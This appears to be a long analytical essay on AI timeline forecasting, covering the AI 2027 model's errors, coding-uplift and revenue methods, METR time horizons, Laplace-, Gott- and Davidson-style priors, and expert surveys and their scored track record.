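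One bug alone shifted the forecast by nine months. The model represented AI's help as a multiplier on the speed of research, rising from 1.1 to 8.5. The code raised this multiplier in equal ratios, which made it 3.06 at the halfway point. But a multiplier of 1 means no help, so the code should have raised the multiplier minus 1 in equal ratios. That amount goes from 0.1 to 7.5 and is 0.87 at the halfway point, which gives a multiplier of 1.87.

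They replied to the point about nanoseconds that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time, because the ease of the next doubling depends on how capable AI is, not on the calendar. That seems a fair account of how to use such a curve, but the date still depends on two numbers, the present doubling time and the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The horizon becomes infinite after a wait equal to the first number divided by the second. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, the wait is 45 months at 10%, 30 months at 15% and 56 months at 8%. The authors planned to use 8% as their median in the next model, and said they were still highly uncertain about it.

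Their main argument for a faster-than-exponential curve was that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. If such an AI ever arrives, the trend must bend upwards before then. They also argued that the skills needed for long tasks, such as planning and noticing mistakes, carry over from one long task to another, so extending the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should take less new ability than extending it from one minute to two. On reflection, they thought 45% had been too low.

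The argument about infinity is good, given how METR defines a horizon, but it doesn't show when the bend begins. Lifland guessed that it begins at horizons of weeks to months, beyond anything METR had measured. Within the measured range, there is some evidence against doublings getting easier. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and climbs steadily after that, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The AI 2027 model started at 15 minutes, in the middle of the range where difficulty barely rises. This may partly explain its short doubling time, although growth has stayed exponential on the harder tasks since.

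titotal also objected to people making life decisions on the strength of a model with neither a strong theory nor a successful test behind it. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes plus a model are better than vibes alone. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on AI's arrival date either way, and a person who ignores the question because it is speculative has in effect assumed that the date is far off.

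This is right but incomplete, and the case partly counts against it. When the model came out, Lifland's own median was 2030, later than the result of either method, because he distrusted the model. The corrected version gave late 2029, which was closer to his unexplained judgement than to the published results. But titotal could find a nine-month bug only because the team had published its code, and a hunch can't be checked that way. An explicit model is most useful to people who will check it. Readers who only see the graphs may be worse off than if someone had given them a guess and said it was a guess.

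### Coding uplift

By August 2026 the team trusted time horizons somewhat less, for two reasons given in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, and perhaps no finite horizon does. People also disagree about how sharply the trend bends, so their forecasts differ enormously. The team kept the time-horizon method in its new AI Futures Model but added two others, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers.

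The team likes uplift best, and the AI Futures Project offers a simple version with three inputs. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, for the same reason that the 2025 code should have subtracted 1. If *u* is uplift today, *U* is uplift when the Automated Coder arrives and *D* is the doubling time of uplift minus 1, then

wait = *D* × log₂((*U* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at arrival. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19. That is 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Other inputs give other dates:

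| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at arrival | Wait | Date, counting from August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.1 | 5 months | 20 | 38 months | October 2029 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 months | early 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The uplift at arrival matters least, though it looks like the hardest input to know. Raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. Uplift today and the doubling time matter a great deal. If they are 1.1 and ten months, the Automated Coder arrives in late 2032.

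Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2 after looking at sources that disagree. The only one that measured speed directly, METR's trial of working developers, had found the lowest uplift, between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR itself thought too low. Anthropic's staff, asked in April 2026 how much AI sped them up, gave answers averaging 4. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole.

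The doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. But the earlier figure was a median among especially heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one was a geometric mean. The team lengthened the doubling time to three and a half months because the newest model was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt felt that growth was slower. As the team argues, the surveys can still be a decent guide to growth if staff always exaggerate by a similar amount. But this influential input still rests on people's impressions, and the forecasters have adjusted it twice by judgement.

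No data supports the uplift of 20 at arrival. The full model's median was 32, and the team lowered it because companies can also use AI inefficiently and still get the work done. A reader of the update made a more basic objection, that speeding up programmers does not show that AI can work without them. Suppose AI did 95% of the work instantly and only people could do the other 5%. Uplift would be 20, but a company that fired its programmers would finish nothing. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task, and that the difficulty of the last ones follows a particular distribution. That may well be true, but forecasters cannot infer it from a trend in uplift.

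### Revenue, and three methods that agree

Revenue is much easier to measure. The leading AI developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and the index is rising by about 15 points a year. But revenue also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. The forecasters therefore assumed that growth would soon slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. They also had to guess a company's revenue at the time it first had an Automated Coder.

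The three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck by this because he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce, and he became slightly more confident. The agreement deserves some weight, since the methods could easily have disagreed.

However, the agreement between these three methods is much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent studies would be. Each method is a way of choosing how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The same model then calculates when a company will have that much, using the same projections of hardware and research. If those projections are too fast, all three dates are too early.

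The same people also chose the inputs for every method. Forecasters who already expect an Automated Coder in 2028 are likely to find an input reasonable if it leads to 2028, even if they never calculate the date it implies. They had plenty of room to do this, since Lifland's and Jurkovic's target horizons in 2025 differed by a factor of 80. The team acknowledged in a footnote that it might have been subconsciously biased, and added that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs. A more convincing test would be to have people who disagree about the date choose the inputs separately, then check whether the three methods still agree.

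The forecast's methods agreed with one another, but they shared an error that events soon revealed. In August, even Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. After METR's November estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all moved the likely date to 2027. Greenblatt, whose judgement had gone into the inputs, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

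Zvi thinks the new forecast goes somewhat too far, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He warns that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates dramatically change the forecast dates.

### Harder tasks and real work

Time horizons have become harder to measure because METR has too few tasks that are difficult for the newest models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier models' horizons rose through the range of one to four hours in 2025, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, but the newest models failed relatively few of them.

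METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that no task was longer than 30 hours, and that the limited choice of tasks often made horizon estimates uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

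METR released a new version in November with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure. The models did less well on the tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

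This matters for dates because developers can train AI most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Brendan Halstead, one of the August forecasters, had cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at choosing promising experiments, a skill called research taste, but those tasks also had checkable answers.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasters should switch to data on real work. He uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google, where tasks are messier and AI's horizons are far shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. A shorter horizon would not change the forecast date much by itself. If AI's horizon on real work were one-eighth as long as on METR's tasks, closing the gap would take three doublings, or a year at one doubling every four months.

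Naam's more serious claim is that the horizon on real work is also growing more slowly. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon rose much less between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied. A doubling time of eight months instead of four would double the wait, but four months of data from one company is very little evidence for estimating the doubling time.

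## Choosing a starting distribution when little is known

A forecaster who trusts none of these models still needs a starting distribution. Statisticians call this a prior, meaning the probabilities a person holds before looking at the detailed evidence. The simplest prior for strong AI uses only the number of years people have been trying to build it without success.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating probabilities when little is known. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all anyone knows is that it has risen every day so far. According to Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, he assumed 5,000 years of sunrises and calculated odds of about 1,826,251 to 1 that it would rise again.

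To apply the rule to AI, treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of success. Laplace assumed that, before the first trial, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of *n* failures in a row is the average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over all those values, which comes to 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). The chance of *n* + *m* failures is likewise 1 ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that another *m* years will fail after *n* have failed already. Subtract that from 1, and

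P(success within *m* years) = *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

Most people date the field of AI to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 *n* is 70. The chance of strong AI within ten years is then 10 ÷ 81, or 12%. A forecaster could instead start counting in 2012, when AlexNet's success turned researchers towards deep learning. Then *n* is 14, and the chance is 10 ÷ 25, or 40%.

Other start dates are possible too. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, considered several, and the rule gives a different forecast for each:

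| Start | Reason for starting there | Chance within ten years of 2026 | Even chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1650 | Philosophers began trying to represent reasoning as a system of symbols | 3% | 2403 |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 11% | 2108 |
| 1956 | Dartmouth workshop | 12% | 2097 |
| 2000 | People could first afford roughly a brain's worth of computing power | 27% | 2053 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 40% | 2041 |

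Starting the count a year later brings the median a year closer, so the forecast depends mostly on the start date. A start date is right if failures before it reveal little about the chances of success after it. Choosing 2012 therefore assumes that deep learning was a fresh start. That may be true, but it is a claim about how AI works, and the rule was supposed to avoid such claims.

A sceptic could lower the estimate by starting the count in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to automate their work. That start date gives a chance of about 0.2% that strong AI arrives between 2020 and 2036. Davidson replied that technology hardly changed in most of those early years, so they should not count as full trials. If each year is weighted by world population, or by how fast the economy or technology grew, all the years before 1956 amount to only about 140 to 220 trials, and the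 chance rises to between 5% and 7%.

The rule is also flawed because it gives a brand-new field a 50% chance of success in its first year and a 91% chance in its first ten. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the 91% becomes 99%, though nothing about the world has changed. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) proposed a correction in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*. If an event has not happened in *n* years, their version gives it a chance of *m* ÷ (*n* + *m*) of happening in the next *m* years, and the answer is the same in any unit of time. After 70 years of failure, the correction only moves the ten-year chance from 12.3% to 12.5%.

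### Gott and the Berlin Wall

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same corrected formula without mentioning trials. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), he assumed that an observer usually comes across a thing at no special moment in its life. There is then a 50% chance that the moment falls in the middle half of that life. A quarter of the thing's life has passed when the middle half starts, and three quarters have passed when it ends. So with 50% confidence, the thing's remaining life will be between a third and three times its current age. For 95% confidence, the limits are one thirty-ninth and 39 times.

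Gott first tried this argument in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, then eight years old. He told a friend that the wall had a 50% chance of lasting another 2⅔ to 24 years, and it came down 20 years later. For the search for strong AI, which began in 1956, his argument gives a 50% chance that the search ends between 2049 and 2236, and a 95% chance that it ends between late 2027 and 4756.

One success with a wall proves little, but Gott later checked the 313 world leaders who were in power on the day his paper appeared. The 95% formula held for 94.55% of them, with one case still to be decided. This was a fair test because the day was arbitrary, with nothing special about it for most of the leaders. But most people asking when strong AI will arrive are asking now because AI has recently been improving fast, so their timing is not arbitrary.

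In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Carlton Caves objected that the rule has a little truth to it but that Gott was wrong to treat it as universal. The rule uses only a thing's age, and people usually know more than that. Davidson gives the example of a month-old building, which nobody should expect to last only about one more month, because most buildings last far longer.

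The argument also depends on what "no special moment" means. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested picking a random person interested in the question instead of a random year. If the number of such people grows exponentially, most of them live near the end, and the typical one lives one doubling before it. If their number doubled every five years, the median wait would be five years instead of seventy.

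### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson kept Laplace's method but replaced its 50% chance of success in the first year. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much time, research and computing power had gone into AI, and that nobody had yet built AGI. He defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. If the chance of success in the first trial is 1/*N*, the formula becomes

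P(success within *m* trials) = *m* ÷ (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. For other values, *N* − 1 is the number of trials that someone in 1956 would have thought gave an even chance of success. (Davidson also let the speed of learning from failure vary, but within the range he considered reasonable this changed little.)

To choose *N* he used reference classes, which are groups of similar past cases. The class he found most informative was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out, he took a 25% chance of success in a century as a conservative estimate, which makes *N* about 300. An optimistic reading gave 50. Two other classes suggested lower bounds for *N*. Inventions that transform work and society are so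 rare that *N* should be above 130. And if scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies, a value below 100 would imply an implausible number of successes every decade. Notable mathematical conjectures, of which about one in 170 had been solved per year of research, had the best data, but he trusted this class least.

Davidson called all of these arguments fairly weak and settled on *N* = 300, within a range from 100 to 1,000. That gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. With *N* this large, the start date has little effect. The chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026 is 2.6% counting from 1956 and 3.1% counting from 2012. The result now depends mostly on the first-trial probability, which he thought was the hardest input to determine.

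He then defined a trial as a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI, so more trials happen when the field grows quickly. He assumed AI research was growing at 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rose to 8%. When he instead defined a trial as a 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest system, the chance was 15%. He gave each of the three definitions a weight of 30% and assigned the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible, which produced a chance of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he considered plausible gave figures from 1% to 18% for 2036.

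### Davidson's figures in 2026

Some of the inputs are out of date. Davidson assumed that by 2036 computation would be a hundred times cheaper and the largest training run would cost between $100 million and $100 billion. These assumptions imply a run between about 2,000 and 2 million times the size of GPT-3's. By early 2025, Grok-3's training run had reached about a thousand times the size of GPT-3's. If training runs keep growing 3.6-fold a year, the rate in the figures Crox collected, they will pass the top of Davidson's range in about 2031.

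Another peculiarity of the framework is that Davidson's original inputs now give a lower chance of AGI by 2036 than they did at the start, despite five years of enormous improvement in AI. He calculated that his central estimate would fall from 8% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025, and by most people's definitions it hadn't. The expert panel described earlier gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, though under a different definition.

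This does not refute Davidson, who left out AI's achievements on purpose and listed the omission as a weakness. He wanted a starting point that people could adjust for their own views of the technology. But his 8% and the 4.6% are unsuitable as forecasts, because the framework treats the past seventy years as a series of identical failures and ignores the difference between the AI of 1970 and the AI of 2026.

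One lesson Davidson drew still seems right. Anyone who starts out expecting a hard problem learns little from decades without a solution. With *N* at 300, seventy years of failure lower the chance of success in the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. The long run of failure is therefore weak evidence against success coming soon, although people often say it rules that out.

### An even spread over computation

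Another prior spreads belief over the amount of computation that strong AI needs, with end points taken from the biological anchors. Davidson set the lower end at 10²¹ FLOP, about what a brain performs in two weeks, reasoning that developers would have to run a system for at least that long to test it. He set the upper end at 10⁴¹ FLOP, Cotra's figure for the whole of evolution. He assigned 20% to the possibility that strong AI needs even more than that and divided the other 80% equally among the twenty orders of magnitude between the two ends, so each tenfold increase in computation gets 4%.

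By 2020, developers had ruled out 2.7 of the twenty. The chance of AGI by 2036 was 15% under one of his assumptions about spending and 29% under the other.

Under Laplace's rule, each failed year makes success in the next year less likely, but under this prior each failed order of magnitude makes success in the next one more likely, because fewer are left. The difference comes entirely from the upper end point. An upper end point doesn't work properly in Davidson's main framework, because the framework's distributions have such long tails. Suppose AGI needs at least 10²⁰ FLOP and someone is 90% sure that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. The main framework then gives a better than even chance that 10²³ is enough. If that person becomes 95% sure, it gives a better than even chance that 10²¹ is enough.

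The forecast from an even spread depends heavily on where the spread ends and what it measures, even though such a spread looks neutral. If training runs keep growing 3.6-fold a year, the chance of strong AI in the ten years from 2026 is 29%. Lowering the upper end to 10³⁵ FLOP, near Alexander's estimate of the distance to strong AI, raises that chance to 49%. Keeping the original upper end but counting effective compute, which has grown about 10.7-fold a year, gives 64%.

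### Indifferent about what?

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked for the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer depends on which quantity is random. It is one third if one picks the chord's two ends at random, one half if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles, and one quarter if one picks the chord's midpoint at random within the circle.

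The same problem affects every prior in this section. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* includes a small version of it: a forecaster who treats every probability as equally likely does not treat all *odds* as equally likely, and ignorance gives no reason to prefer one to the other. For strong AI, the choice makes a large difference:

| What the forecaster counts | Chance within ten years of 2026 |
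| --- | --- |
| Years since 1956, with Davidson's central first-trial probability | 3% |
| Years since 1956, with Laplace's rule | 12% |
| Orders of magnitude of training computation | 29% |
| Years since 2012, with Laplace's rule | 40% |
| Orders of magnitude of effective compute | 64% |
| Total years of work by AI researchers | 65% |

(The last row applies Gott's formula to effort instead of time. If effort has grown steadily at 11% a year, the total will be 2.84 times as large in ten years, and 1.84 ÷ 2.84 is 65%.)

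Someone who doesn't know which quantity matters has no neutral way to choose a row of the table. The obvious approach is to use several rows and see what they have in common, as Davidson did with his three kinds of trial. The table's estimates still range from 3% to 65%, but that rules out many other possible estimates.

A critic could object that the range looks bounded only because sensible rows were chosen. Applying Gott's formula to the raw number of operations in a training run would make strong AI all but certain within ten years, since that number would grow more than 300,000-fold. But there is a reason to leave this row out, which is that the same method would have failed in the past. Computation became about fifty times cheaper in a typical decade between 1956 and 2020, so the method would have wrongly given strong AI about a 98% chance of arriving in each of those decades.

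We can compare more moderate priors in the same way. Laplace's rule, started in 1956, gave only a 1 in 71 chance that researchers would still be without strong AI after seventy years, while Davidson's central prior gave 81%. Someone who trusted the two equally in 1956 should now trust Davidson's about 58 times as much as Laplace's. This comparison is biased towards priors that expected failure, and most of all towards the view that AGI is impossible. But the bias is small if the other priors also gave early success a low probability. Davidson found that a 20% belief in impossibility, set against his central prior, would have grown only to 23% by 2020.

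Comparing priors sets some bounds on reasonable belief, but the bounds are wide and depend partly on judgement about which quantities could plausibly matter.

### Outside view and inside view

Forecasters who take the outside view rely on reference classes and ignore the details of the case. The inside view uses those details, such as what current systems can and can't yet do. Epoch AI's 2023 review of models found that the outside-view models had medians after 2100, far later than the median of Cotra's inside-view model. When Epoch's staff weighted the models by how much they trusted each one, Davidson's got 28%, second only to Cotra's.

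Forecasters often combine the two by starting from the outside view and moving away from it only as far as they are sure of the details. On this account, someone who doubts their own early forecast should move it later, towards the wider distribution. Yudkowsky attacks this habit in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where a character called Humbali tells him that, since he might be wrong, he should shift towards Cotra's forecast of 2050 because her distribution is more spread out and therefore humbler.

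Yudkowsky responds by asking about an even wider distribution. Humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so by Gott's kind of reasoning the median wait is another 50,000 years. That distribution is extremely spread out, yet it implies roughly 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, which Humbali has to admit sounds overconfident. A distribution can spread its probability widely over the distant future and still put very little on the next decade. Uncertainty alone is therefore not a reason to expect a later date.

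Yudkowsky argues more broadly that a number obtained by bad reasoning should not become the centre of a wide distribution. Widening the range around Moravec's estimate of 2010 would have left 2010 in the middle, when the right response was to throw it out. A past case can supply a base rate only if it is similar enough to the new one, and he thinks evolution producing a brain is not similar enough to people building an AI.

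This counts against Davidson's prior too, if his reference classes are as weak as he says. One commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer of his report, called the framework useless because AI research never had a clear first trial. Davidson defends the trials as only a convenient way to generate a distribution. He tried a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after about fifty years its yearly chances were within a factor of two of the original's. This addresses the objection about trials but not the objection about reference classes.

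Throwing out every anchor leaves only intuition, which is harder for others to check. Yudkowsky declined to name a median, though he conceded that his behaviour implied one well before 2050. He also said he moves his estimates a little later because events have usually taken longer than he guessed. This adjustment is also an outside view, with his own past guesses as the reference class, and it is probably better than one based on evolution or famous conjectures. It seems sensible to weight each anchor by how closely its cases resemble this one, and to give some no weight.

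Forecasters with good records have moved in Yudkowsky's direction. Samotsvety, a team chosen for its success in forecasting contests, made its AGI dates considerably earlier. Epoch AI, which included this update in its review, attributes much of the change to the team's shift from outside-view to inside-view models.

### 2030 or 2045

Priors of this kind are most useful for challenging people who are nearly certain. Suppose someone cites the long history of failure and gives strong AI less than a 1% chance of arriving within ten years. By Davidson's formula, *N* would have to be above 920, so this person must think a forecaster in 1956 should have expected the job to take more than nine centuries. Someone else may be 99% sure that strong AI will arrive within ten years. Even Laplace's rule, which is absurdly optimistic about new fields, gives only a 91% chance of success in the first ten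 years of a field founded today. Either person could be right, but they would need strong evidence about AI itself to justify their confidence.

The same priors don't help forecasters choose between 2030 and 2045, because the result depends on the start date. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of strong AI by 2045 is 21% (19 ÷ 90) if the count starts in 1956, and the chance by 2030 is also 21% (4 ÷ 19) if it starts in 2012. To choose between those forecasts, forecasters have to decide whether the years of failure before deep learning are still relevant, and they can't use the rule to decide that.

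## Learning from other forecasters

Since priors leave the date so uncertain, most people who need a date look at others' forecasts. People who have studied the subject for years still disagree by more than two decades, though some of that gap arises because they are answering different questions.

### The spread in late 2026

The earliest dates come from people who follow the AI companies closely. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work, arrives before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Both forecasts assume that nobody slows development down. In *Responding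 to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says he expects superintelligence by 2030.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports that by February 2026 Amodei put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, and still thought it might be only a few years away.

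Metaculus, a site where thousands of people forecast and earn points for accuracy, has two popular questions about general AI (AGI). According to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the harder one requires a system that can answer expert questions on any subject, pass programming interviews, assemble a Lego set and pass a Turing test. Ord's essay for Forethought cites a chart in which the site's average forecast of the wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years, though he calls the crowd's distribution very broad.

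The later dates come mostly from surveys. Besides its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, whose median was 2047. The research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. It collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, as reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast |
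| --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a slowdown |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Metaculus | General AI that passes a Turing test, among other things | About five years away |
| Amodei | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | 90% by early 2036 |
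| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI on sale that most of the panel recognises | Median 2050, quartiles 2039 and 2065, given an 80% chance before 2100 |

Different definitions do not fully explain this. The panel's AGI only has to do non-physical work, and it may cost more than a person. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed were asked about *every* task, at lower cost than a person, which sounds much harder. Yet they gave an earlier date, and they answered more than a year before the panel did. Either the two groups really disagree about AI, or the way the questions were asked shifted their answers by years.

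### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Patel brought two of these forecasters together in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He reports that Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance, and Erdil about a 20% chance, that an intelligence explosion before 2029 would produce AIs more competent than any human expert. In the conversation, Erdil himself said 10% to 20%.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which better AIs use a fixed stock of computing power and real-world data more efficiently for AI research, which produces still better AIs. Erdil doubts that this loop would continue through many orders of magnitude before it stopped, and thinks there is too little evidence for high confidence. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research becomes fully automated in 2027. After that, he expects a large acceleration in which weaknesses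 such as AI's need for huge amounts of data would soon disappear.

The disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil looks enormous in years but more modest in probability. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. If Erdil gives full automation a 20% chance of arriving before 2029 and a 50% chance by 2040, he adds only about 2.5 percentage points a year in between. Because his probability rises so slowly, shifting 30 points into the next two years moves the median by more than a decade. Both men said that the gap in their probabilities was not huge, and that civilisation needs a better plan in either case.

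### What surveys measure

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about human-level AI in two ways. One question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other concerns "full automation of labor", when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the second date should be no later than the first. Respondents have put it decades later in every survey:

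| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, so a small sample cannot explain its gap of 69 years. AI Impacts noted that the two questions got very different answers "as always". In 2016 the question about all occupations followed questions about particular ones, which may have led people to think of jobs that would be hard to automate. Alexander suspects that many respondents had no settled view and formed one as they read. A computer-vision researcher, for example, may never have thought about when machines will do everything. Quoting 2047 from this survey without 2116 gives only one of two answers to nearly the same question.

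The published dates also depend on how the analysts process the answers. Each respondent supplies three points, such as the years by which they give a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each person's points and then averages the curves. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually misses some of the three points. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and averaging them both take judgement.

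Who answers a survey also matters. For its latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and had a response rate of 10%. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. These researchers know the most about unreleased systems, but they also have the most reason to believe in them.

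In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about three scenarios, which described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI could handle about half of freelance software jobs that take an expert eight hours, and household robots could load some dishwashers. There was no option for stagnation, so a respondent might take the slow scenario as the least that could reasonably happen. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already come true.

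A second, more damaging objection was that the institute had misreported what its survey measured. It had asked what *percentage of panellists* would choose each scenario in 2030, then reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. These are different quantities. Suppose one forecaster is certain that progress will be moderate and that a quarter of the panel will misjudge it as rapid. Another thinks there is a one in four chance that everyone will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both answer 25%, but the first gives rapid progress no chance. After titotal, the critic of the AI 2027 model, took up the objection, the institute corrected its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

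This objection doesn't apply to the median of 2050, because for AGI the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, but that median is still subject to the general sensitivity to wording. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as lightning strikes. The report's author replied that very small probabilities pose a special measurement problem. That is fair, and forecasts of AI dates rarely involve such small numbers, but a gap of 69 years shows that they have other problems.

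### The scores so far

Nobody can score forecasts of strong AI yet, but the people who make them have also made many forecasts whose dates have passed. Todd joined the institute's panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he scored the panel's forecasts and several others. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

| Event | Forecast | Result |
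| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon reaches three hours | Most forecasters: end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
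| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the first two rows were bolder than most of the panel's. He attributes his errors to two mistakes. He could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also did not realize that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

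The mathematics forecast is the most striking failure, both because of its size and because the predicted date moved later even as AI improved. In 2023, researchers put such a result 27 years away, in about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. A year later, the forecast was about 2054. Different samples could explain a four-year shift, but it fits a habit that Alexander found in the earlier surveys, where people partly answer "how hard does this sound?" and give the same distance from the present whenever they are asked.

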